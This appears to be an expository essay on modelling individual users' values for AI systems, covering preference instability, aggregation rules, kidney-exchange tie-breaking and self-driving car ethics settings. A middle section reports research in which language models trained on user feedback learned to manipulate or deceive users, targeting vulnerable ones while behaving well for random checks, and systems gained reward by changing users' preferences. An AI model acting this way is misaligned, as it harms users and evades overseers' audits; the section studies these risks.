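Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict her answers. If she gives her usual answer to a question 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong about 20% of the time on that question. Designers should therefore compare a profile's accuracy with the user's consistency, which requires asking some questions more than once. An accuracy of 78% would be excellent for someone who gives her usual answers 80% of the time, but poor for someone who always answers the same way.

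Models trained on one session also became less accurate over the sessions that followed. For people who were unstable on both measures, error rose significantly when the training data came from session one, three or four, and narrowly missed significance for session two. The rise was gradual, and for models trained on the first session, doubling the number of questions since training added a little under one percentage point of error. After a week or so, a profile is only slightly less accurate than a new one, but the study cannot show how much worse it would be after a year.

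The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. It predicted individuals less well than the personal models in all four groups. GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, and its input described only the differences between the two patients, not who was answering. The result is good evidence that one model of the average person misses differences between people, but very little evidence of how well a current model could do with a person's earlier answers or reasons in its prompt.

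These figures exclude most of the 1,227 attentive participants because they completed fewer than three valid sessions, and they may have been more or less stable than those who stayed. All the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, but professionals may not be much steadier. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight scores, and judging proposals differs from making moral choices.

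### What people say they are doing

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. The participants discussed which features should matter, chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Much of what they described does not fit a weighted sum:

- **Thresholds.** Half of the participants transformed a feature before using it. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependants, since losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two.
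- **Pruning.** Some ignored small differences. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on life expectancy instead, although she thought waiting time was relevant.
- **Hierarchies and tie-breakers.** One participant looked first at years of life gained and considered dependants only if the patients were close on that. A few would use contested features, such as non-medical ones, only to break ties.
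- **Interactions.** For two participants, dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to suggest that they were.

People could also give weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some participants treated waiting time as a measure of urgency, others as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and others thought of it as a queue and cared about fairness. If a new treatment made dialysis painless, only some of them would have reason to care less about waiting time, but a model of their past choices could not identify which.

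Most participants said that assigning each feature a weight was close to what they did or were trying to do, though they could not give exact numbers. A weighted sum can therefore summarise someone's priorities fairly and still get particular cases wrong. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with models that learn rules for processing each feature before combining the features. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's answers at least as accurately as earlier models, and their rules are easier to compare with the reasons people give.

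Four of the 20 people interviewed also changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after surgery shouldn't matter, then realised during a comparison that they might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgments, and some of these six wanted facts that the descriptions left out. A person who makes different assumptions about missing facts on different occasions may give different answers even if her values haven't changed.

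### Earlier, later, average or considered?

When someone answers the same question differently at different times, a system can follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average of the two or the view the person reaches after thinking about it. Suppose an electric car charger's software asks a driver on ten evenings whether she would pay a pound more to charge at noon, and she agrees five times. The average is a sensible summary if her answers alternate, because she is close to indifferent at that price. But if she agrees on the first five evenings and refuses on the last five, the average is misleading because she was never indifferent.

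Her response instability is 50% in both cases because the measure ignores the order of her answers. A designer who looks at the order needs enough answers to rule out luck. With six answers split evenly, a single switch halfway through would happen by chance one time in ten. With ten answers, it would happen less than one time in a hundred.

People with stable answers based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, in which case a system should prefer their earlier, more careful answers. But the participants may also have been working out what they really cared about, in which case the later answers are better. The choices are the same either way, which the researchers regard as a basic limitation of learning preferences from choices alone.

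More varied data could help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Answers become faster or simpler late in a session and recover after a break | Rely on answers from early in each session and ask fewer questions at a time |
| Learning | Answers change over the first few sessions, then settle | Treat the first sessions as practice and use the settled answers |
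| Reflection | The person switches once, can say why, and prefers the later answer when she sees both | Follow the later view |
| Randomness | Answers vary without a trend, mostly in close calls | Average them, and ask her when a close call is important |
| Missing facts | Answers stop varying when the question supplies the fact | Add the fact to the question |

Keswani and colleagues mention existing techniques for several of these cases, such as giving recent choices more weight or training models to tolerate random errors. The wrong technique can do harm. A method that favours recent answers would treat the effects of fatigue as a change in the person's views, and one that smooths out noise would delay the system's response to a real change.

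The most direct test is to ask the driver why her answers differ, but people can invent reasons afterwards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* suggests this may be why experts' stated criteria did not always help models predict their scores. It would be safer to also check whether her reason predicts her next few choices.

Sometimes there is no preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers who train chatbots on human ratings often overlook this. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other things that a rating might record:

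- **Non-attitudes.** People who have no opinion answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Repeating the question after some time helps to reveal this.
- **Constructed preferences.** People put a view together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Asking the same thing in different words can reveal this, as with a treatment that 90% of patients survive or 10% die from.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The question itself may be at fault, as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Both may answer with perfect consistency, so repeating the question will not expose the problem.

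In a test on two existing datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers had therefore not cancelled out when the ratings were combined.

However, removing inconsistent people is risky when building personal models, because they are users too. In the kidney study, it could exclude the 55 people who weighed many features in much the same way each time but wavered over hard cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend keeping partly consistent answers and weighting them suitably.

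When a decision is serious, a person's considered view is the most attractive target to model. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites research showing that people who judge quickly rely on cues such as how fluent a text sounds, while those who judge later can take account of how things turned out. A chatbot user might rate advice highly when she reads it and regret following it a month later. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views.

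This effort is worth more for some decisions than for others. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a single survey may be enough where 80–90% stability is acceptable or where people are likely to have clear preferences. The charger could reasonably learn from one session and let the driver override it. For kidneys, Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating the same questions at different times.

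### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Waiting for a person's views to settle assumes that they settle on their own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when a system can influence the preferences used to score it.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, and at first he would score being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and the system has ten chances to act. The value of showing him a conspiracy theory every time depends on which Bob does the scoring:

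| Whose judgment counts | Total score | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Converts him |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Leaves him alone |

A system that follows the user's latest preferences can therefore do better by changing them, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone. Its data would also look excellent, because after the first step Bob would give the same answer every time and his response instability would be zero. Stability is evidence that a preference will last, but it cannot show that the person would have reached it without the system's influence.

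Following Bob's original preferences solves the problem here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, the system would keep him one, and would even convert him back if he changed his mind. A profile that never updates has the same fault, since it holds people to views they may have good reason to abandon.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help either. If a system scored by Bob's judgment at each moment could act only once, it would leave him alone, because the first conspiracy theory loses it 100 points. But a system that plans over a short period may choose clickbait, which scores well today but makes people trust its recommendations less tomorrow.

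Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This protects people from unwanted influence, but it could also rule out a tutor or therapist whose help they would appreciate only later. They conclude that designers cannot avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

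The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how its actions change people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) later tested whether systems learn to exploit their influence on people. Language models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

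Two experiments from April 2026 tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgments beyond a single conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged, which makes it unlikely that people were simply answering differently the second time. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and by 0.73 in their inclination towards consequences.

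In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed on average.

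One weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer again. The neutral chatbot's average started near the middle, so it would not reveal this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation for the change in ratings. They also found that people considered the two chatbots equally convincing and likeable, and infer that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, apparently without having asked them directly.

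These effects lasted longer than the brief shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, perhaps because the chatbots in the two newer experiments were built to argue for a particular position. Advice matched to a user's value profile also favours the same values every time, so it could strengthen them, as a value-ranked feed might. Nobody has yet tested this over months.

Users' approval would be a poor safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, Claude told people that a partner or relative was "toxic" without asking what they cared about. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe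 potential for distortion received more positive ratings than average.

The researchers could usually see only the potential for distortion, not whether anyone's values had changed, and some people may like being told what to do. Still, a system that updated a user's profile from such ratings would treat them as evidence that the profile was accurate. A designer could test whether the system was changing users' values by keeping a dated copy of each profile and withholding personalisation from a random group of users for a few months. If the personalised users' values moved further toward their own profiles than the other group's did, personalisation would probably be part of the cause.

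## Decisions that affect several people

Even a stable and accurate profile describes only what one person wants. When profiles conflict over a shared decision, the system also needs a rule for combining them, which has to come from outside the profiles.

Ana and Ben, who weight privacy and convenience in opposite ways, did best when their phone assistant decided separately for each of them. Suppose they move in together and share a smart speaker. It can keep all their data in the home, share it with other services, or keep some and share some. This compromise scores 4 for both privacy and convenience, so it is worth 4 to each of them.

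| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all data in the home | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Share data | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A rule that maximises the total score selects one of the one-sided options and needs a tie-breaker to decide which. A rule that protects the worse-off person selects the compromise, which lowers the total by 2 points. Both rules use the same correct scores, so learning more about Ana's and Ben's values would not show which rule to use.

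The total also treats a point for Ana as equal to a point for Ben. If Ana cared twice as much about the whole issue, her scores would double, and keeping the data at home would win with a total of 19. Her profile cannot show this because its weights add up to 1, so they measure only how she divides her concern between privacy and convenience.

Ana and Ben could take turns on some decisions. If the speaker followed Ana's preferences one week and Ben's the next, each would average 5, which is better for both than the compromise. This would work well for choosing music but badly for privacy, since Ana can't take back what the speaker shared during Ben's week. Taking turns is impossible when the decision is who gets a single donated kidney.

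Averaging people's weights into one profile does not avoid the problem either. An option's score under the average weights equals the average of its individual scores, so the option with the highest total still ranks first.

### Voting with a model of each person

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used averaged weights to automate decisions for a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Their method has four steps:

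1. **Collect comparisons.** Each voter sees pairs of outcomes and chooses the one she finds more acceptable.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The software estimates how much weight she gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who die.
3. **Summarise the models.** It averages everyone's weights into a single model, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
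4. **Vote at the moment of decision.** The car uses the summary to work out how people would rank the outcomes it faces, and applies a voting rule.

The car would reach the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate what to do.

Voting rules often disagree, so somebody would normally have to choose one. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this choice with an idea called swap-dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Here is an invented electorate:

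| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% | B, A, C | 15% |
| A, C, B | 20% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 20% | C, B, A | 10% |

A wins the comparison in every row, so it swap-dominates B. It also swap-dominates C. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an outcome that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. They also prove that in their summary model, the outcome with the highest average score always swap-dominates the rest. The car can therefore pick that outcome without holding a vote.

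In real electorates, one option does not always swap-dominate another. In the earlier example of chatbot answers, most people preferred A to B but B had the higher Borda count, so neither answer swap-dominates the other. A summary model cannot represent this kind of disagreement. Averaging the weights already acts as a voting rule, so the choice of rule is effectively made in the third step, where it is easier to overlook.

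Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because they have larger weights. Suppose one voter's model scores A 3 points above B, and two other voters' models score A 1 point below B. A has the higher average score, so the car chooses A. But the models predict that the first voter would nearly always choose A and that each of the others would choose B 84% of the time, so B's expected share of the votes is about 56%.

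Noothigattu and colleagues found that using the summary rarely changed the result. They used answers from 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website and compared the summary's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten.

These percentages do not measure how well the system matches what the voters themselves would choose, because both sides of the comparison rely on the models. Each voter made about 14 comparisons, which is too few to reliably estimate one person's weights for 23 features. In a simulation with only ten features, the group choice was right 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Averaging over a million people should cancel many random errors, but it would not remove errors that most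 of the models share.

The respondents chose to visit a website about self-driving cars and crashes. Their answers are good evidence of what a very large number of such visitors thought about simplified dilemmas whose outcomes were certain, but much weaker evidence of what the public thinks, in any country or worldwide. A large sample reduces errors due to chance, but if older people were less likely to visit the site, recruiting another million visitors in the same way would still leave them underrepresented. The sample also wasn't designed to represent the pedestrians and passengers a particular fleet of cars would put at risk.

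### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave people's moral judgments a smaller role. A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If two patients each match the other's donor, the two pairs can swap. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

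For example, suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient's donor can help only one of the other two. Either choice leads to two transplants, so a standard algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues used people's judgments to make this choice.

They first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age, health-related behaviour and general health received the most support, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its support. Only 18 people suggested counting dependants, and most participants did not consider race acceptable. The researchers at least asked people which features may count, whereas the Moral Machine included gender and fitness from the start.

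Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers pooled the answers and used the Bradley–Terry model to give each type of patient a score:

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 |
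| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then chooses the set with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

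This restriction matters because an algorithm that maximised total score would save one young, healthy patient who rarely drank over four young patients with cancer in remission, whose scores total only 0.945. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another. Nobody in the survey had endorsed this trade, because Freedman and colleagues never asked anyone to compare one patient with four.

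In 20 simulations of an exchange, each covering five years, both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm gave all eight types of patient about the same chance of a match, while the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had roughly the same good chance of being matched under either algorithm. The public's view of older drinkers would therefore barely affect an older drinker in an easily matched pair, but could mean that one in a hard-to-match pair gets no transplant.

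The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. For breaking ties, the system mainly needs the right order, so it tolerates small errors unless two types of patient score so closely that an error would swap them. Since people often change their minds about hard kidney cases, a designer should check whether the order stays the same when the same people answer again.

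Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores on real patients. Their respondents were online workers who may not represent the public, and a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff. The researchers admit the right mix of people is unclear, since medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much a patient's children should count.

### From the majority to the most distant person

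Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, make the choice of rule explicit. Their method looks for a group profile that is as close as possible to everyone's individual profiles, and a number called p determines what "close" means:

distance = [ sum over people and values of (influence × |person's figure − group's figure|^p) ]^(1/p)

The figures can be weights or positions in a ranking. When p is 1, the method adds up everyone's disagreements, and the best group figure for each value is the median, or middle answer. When p is 2, the best group figure is the average. As p grows, large disagreements count for more, until only the largest matters and the group figure is halfway between the lowest and highest answers.

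Suppose five neighbours share an electric car and give the environment weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. In the charger example, night charging is the better option below a weight of about 0.36, and noon charging is better above it.

| p | Group weight on the environment | When the car charges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.30 | Night |
| 2 (average) | 0.32 | Night |
| Infinity (halfway between extremes) | 0.40 | Noon |

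Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result for p = 1 utilitarian and the result for infinite p egalitarian. The egalitarian rule protects the person whose profile is furthest from the group profile, who may not be the person who does worst from the decision. For example, the midpoint between Ana's and Ben's profiles gives each value a weight of 0.5, and with those weights the speaker still ranks a one-sided option above the compromise. To protect the person who does worst, the system has to keep the profiles separate and compare how each person fares under each option.

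The researchers applied the method to 795 people who took part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Participants had divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices, and earlier research had used these answers to estimate how each person ranked five values. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and protecting nature tied for first. With p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. With infinite p, all five values tied, because for every value, someone ranked it first and someone else ranked it last. The egalitarian profile may therefore give no guidance in a large and varied group.

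Moving from p = 1 to infinite p reduced the largest gap between a person's ranking and the group's from 3 places to 2, and increased the average gap by up to 8%. The outliers gained little from this change because, in this case, the resulting group profile had no priorities.

A second dataset covered 34 European countries and compared religiosity with permissiveness. The researchers measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who considered religion important, which is a rough proxy. When they weighted countries by population, the group preference for religiosity was 0.444 with p = 1, 0.495 with p = 2 and 0.521 with p = 3. Raising p from 2 to 3 therefore switched the priority from permissiveness to religiosity, even though the citizens' answers were the same.

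With infinite p, the figure was 0.580, halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and population no longer made a difference. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest that decision-makers plot the results for different values of p before choosing one. This would at least let them see when the choice matters, but they cannot determine from the data which p is fair.

### Who should set a car's ethics?

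The people in these examples share a device, a car or a public policy. A self-driving car's decisions can also affect strangers, and researchers disagree about whether the passenger's values should count in those decisions.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a three-setting control for self-driving cars. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it gives everyone's life equal importance and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers.

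Their argument is partly legal. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save herself may be able to plead necessity. They doubt any legal system would accept that defence from a programmer who makes the same choice in advance, because the programmer is in no danger and has deliberately chosen more deaths. A passenger who sets the knob is deciding about her own life, so the defence might protect her from punishment. She could still have to pay compensation, and her insurance would presumably cost more in egoistic mode. If only other people are in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

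Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's life 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the stranger. The expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves. If the stranger's risk were 70%, the expected harm of staying would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

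Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone would be safer if the government imposed one setting on autonomous cars that minimises harm. Pan (2022) gives an example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their argument. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars are about to crash, and only the people in one of them can survive. If both cars must minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If every car protects its own passengers, the result depends on which car decides, and an average of 1.5 people die.

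If each car is equally likely to decide, one can work out the chance that a traveller called Johanna dies:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Her own setting affects her risk only when she is alone and her car decides, which happens one time in six, so protecting herself cuts her risk by 17 percentage points whatever the others choose. The other two people's settings affect her only when she is travelling with one of them and the other car decides, which happens one time in three, so her risk rises by 33 points if they protect themselves.

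This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if they all do so. All three travellers would choose to protect themselves, so each would face a 50% risk instead of 33%. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* reports Gogoll and Müller's conclusion that only state regulation can prevent this.

The result depends on how selfish people are. Contissa and colleagues cite 2015 surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. However, in a representative German survey about traffic risks, Krügel found that people were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

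A mild preference for oneself would also do no harm in this example. With the continuous knob at 0.6, a lone traveller's death counts as 0.6 and the two deaths in the other car count as 0.8 together, so her car still minimises deaths. The dilemma arises only if people set the knob above two thirds, valuing their own lives at more than twice a stranger's. A legal limit on the knob could prevent this dilemma and still leave people some choice, although other crashes would need other limits.

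The claim that the mandatory setting benefits everyone relies on each person being equally likely to sit in any seat. Someone who always travels alone would die in every one of these crashes under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if everyone protected themselves. People who always travel together would never die in them under the mandatory setting. The mandatory setting still saves more lives overall, but someone who always travels alone would have a selfish reason to oppose it.

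A mandatory setting could also put people off self-driving cars, as Contissa and colleagues warn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these cars would reduce a country's road deaths from 100 to 50, and that the mandatory setting would prevent another 0.5 by handling dilemmas better. If the setting led 2% of drivers to keep their old cars, about one extra person would die. If dilemmas are rare, how many people switch to safer cars may matter more than how the cars resolve dilemmas.

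Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one takes a life-and-death moral choice away from the individual. He proposes that cars have no rules for choosing one life over another. A German government ethics commission similarly held that human lives must not be "offset" against each other.

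However, it may be impossible to remove ethics from the car entirely. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk even in ordinary traffic, and that a simple rule such as braking does not avoid the issue. If a car passing between a cyclist and a lorry moves closer to the lorry, the cyclist is safer but the passenger may be at greater risk. A designer who refuses to choose between lives in a crash still has to weigh these risks.

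### When people misstate their values

People who know how a system combines their profiles may exaggerate their preferences to get their way. They know what they want and answer falsely to make it more likely, unlike people who give the answer they think they should give.

The five neighbours who share a car have a true average weight on the environment of 0.32, so the car charges at night. If the neighbour whose weight is 0.7 reports 1.0, the average rises to 0.38 and the car charges at noon, as she wanted. If the neighbours at 0.1 and 0.2 then both report 0, the average returns to 0.32. The car charges at night again, as it would with honest reports, but three of the five profiles are now false.

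The median is harder to manipulate. The greenest neighbour is already above the median of 0.3, so reporting a higher number does not change it, and reporting one below 0.3 could only leave it unchanged or move it away from her preference. With infinite p, reporting 1.0 would raise the group weight from 0.40 to 0.55. Infinite p does the most for people with unusual values, but it also gives them the most to gain by exaggerating.

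Rules that protect the worst-off person have a similar weakness if people can rate each outcome directly. Suppose Ana says the compromise is worth 0 to her, the same as sharing all the data. The worse-off person would then appear to get 0 from either option but 1 from keeping all the data at home, so the speaker would keep it there, as Ana wanted. This trick would fail if she could report only her weights on privacy and convenience, because the compromise scores 4 on both values and is worth 4 whatever her weights are.

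Restricting what people can report therefore limits what they can gain by lying, but it also stops them from expressing some true preferences. Ana, for example, might really find any sharing intolerable. Learning preferences from behaviour could make lying more expensive, since a neighbour would have to pay for green electricity to appear green. But someone who can afford it could still buy influence over the shared car.

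Misreporting was probably a minor problem in the kidney and Moral Machine studies, because the respondents had nothing to gain from it. That would change if an exchange asked its own patients, as Freedman and colleagues suggest. A 70-year-old patient would have a strong reason to say that age should not count, whatever she thought before she became ill. But she may sincerely believe it and know more about the subject than a healthy 30-year-old, so excluding everyone with a personal interest would remove some of the best-informed people.

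### People who were never asked

Deshmukh and colleagues want a shared system to take account of everyone it affects. But a system can combine only the profiles it has, so it ignores the views of anyone without one. The passenger who sets a car's ethical knob has agreed to its use, but Bracanović points out that nobody can presume a person on the pavement has consented to die to save the passenger.

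Leaving people out can affect the decision more than the choice of rule does. Suppose three people live downwind of the coal plant that charges the neighbours' car at night, and each gives the environment a weight of 0.9. Including them would raise the average from 0.32 to about 0.54 and the median from 0.3 to 0.5, so the car would charge at noon under either rule. The median protects the neighbours from each other's exaggerations, but it doesn't protect people who have no vote.

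Including everyone is not always fair either. If thousands of people live downwind and each has a tiny stake in this one car, counting them equally would leave the neighbours who pay for it with almost no say. Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula allows different weights, so a designer could give more influence to people with more at stake. Somebody would then have to measure the stakes, and the neighbours and the people downwind would probably disagree about the result.

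When a system cannot ask the people it affects, it could estimate their values from a survey of similar people. This gives them some influence, but they cannot correct the estimate, and it represents people with unusual views poorly. The designer could instead limit what the system may do to the people it affects, regardless of its users' profiles. For example, Contissa and colleagues' knob does not let a passenger who is in no danger choose which strangers the car saves. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm does not let preferences about drinkers or older patients reduce the total number of transplants.

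## Whether a system should follow its user's ethics

Even if the driver's profile is accurate and stable, and nobody shares her car, someone could still deny that her charger should act on the profile. The company behind the charger might know more about the grid than she does, or perhaps a regulator should choose clean charging hours for everyone. A supporter of personal models therefore needs moral reasons for leaving the decision to her.

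### Reasons to let the user decide

The most familiar reason is respect for autonomy. The car is hers, she pays for the electricity and she has to live with the result. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) add in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that control over a system can make people feel that it belongs to them.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make a stricter version of the argument in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They start from the idea that if a reason justifies an action for one person, it justifies the same action for anyone to whom it applies. A company that thwarts a customer's plan for some reason must therefore accept that others with the same reason may thwart its own plans. That would amount to deciding not to do what it has decided to do. So nobody should adopt a plan that they are bound to believe conflicts with another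 person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

The driver plans to charge at noon whenever the power is cleaner then. A company that knows some customers have such plans but still programs every charger for the cheapest hours will sometimes stop her from charging at noon. If the company told her this clearly before she bought the charger, her purchase would count as consent.

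Respecting someone's plan can also mean stopping her. In another of their examples, a woman who wants to catch a bus starts to cross the street without noticing a car, and a bystander pulls her back. She planned to cross only if no cars were coming, so the bystander does not violate her autonomy. By the same reasoning, a charger could ignore a user's hasty tap on "charge now" if she wanted to charge immediately only when the power was clean. But software could read conditions like this into almost any instruction, so it should ask the user before overriding one if there is time.

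The argument from autonomy is stronger for values a user has stated than for values a system has inferred. Kirk and colleagues point out that stating preferences is a conscious, active process, while inferring them treats people as passive. They do not claim that a personalised system will produce results its user would endorse on reflection.

Another reason is that people disagree about values even after careful thought, and often nobody can show that one of them is mistaken. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models often face questions with no single moral answer that everyone can agree on. The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad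 level".

Ethical disagreement among users is a stronger reason to build personal models when a system has to act than when it only gives advice. A charger has to charge at some hour, and any hour the designer picks will suit some owners' values better than others'. A chatbot can instead describe the case for taking a residency and the case for staying at home, then leave the choice to the user.

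Personal models could also reduce the power of whoever sets the default. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 workers supplied 80% of one dataset of human feedback for training language models, and that five contractors supplied half of another. The paper calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", but the name may overstate the workers' power. Such workers usually judge answers by standards that the developers set, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, so much of the power lies with the people who write the guidelines.

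A page of sliders would take away only part of that power, because the company would still choose which values to list, how far each option serves them and where the sliders start. Few people change their settings unprompted, as the YouTube Shorts experiment showed, so the starting positions would decide most outcomes. Kirk and colleagues also warn that minority users may have to do the most work, because the defaults suit them least.

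### From what people prefer to what is right

A preference is a fact about a person, and Kim and colleagues argue that no such fact can show by itself what is right. They give the example of concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. This argument goes from how people behave to whether that behavior is right, an inference from "is" to "ought" that philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

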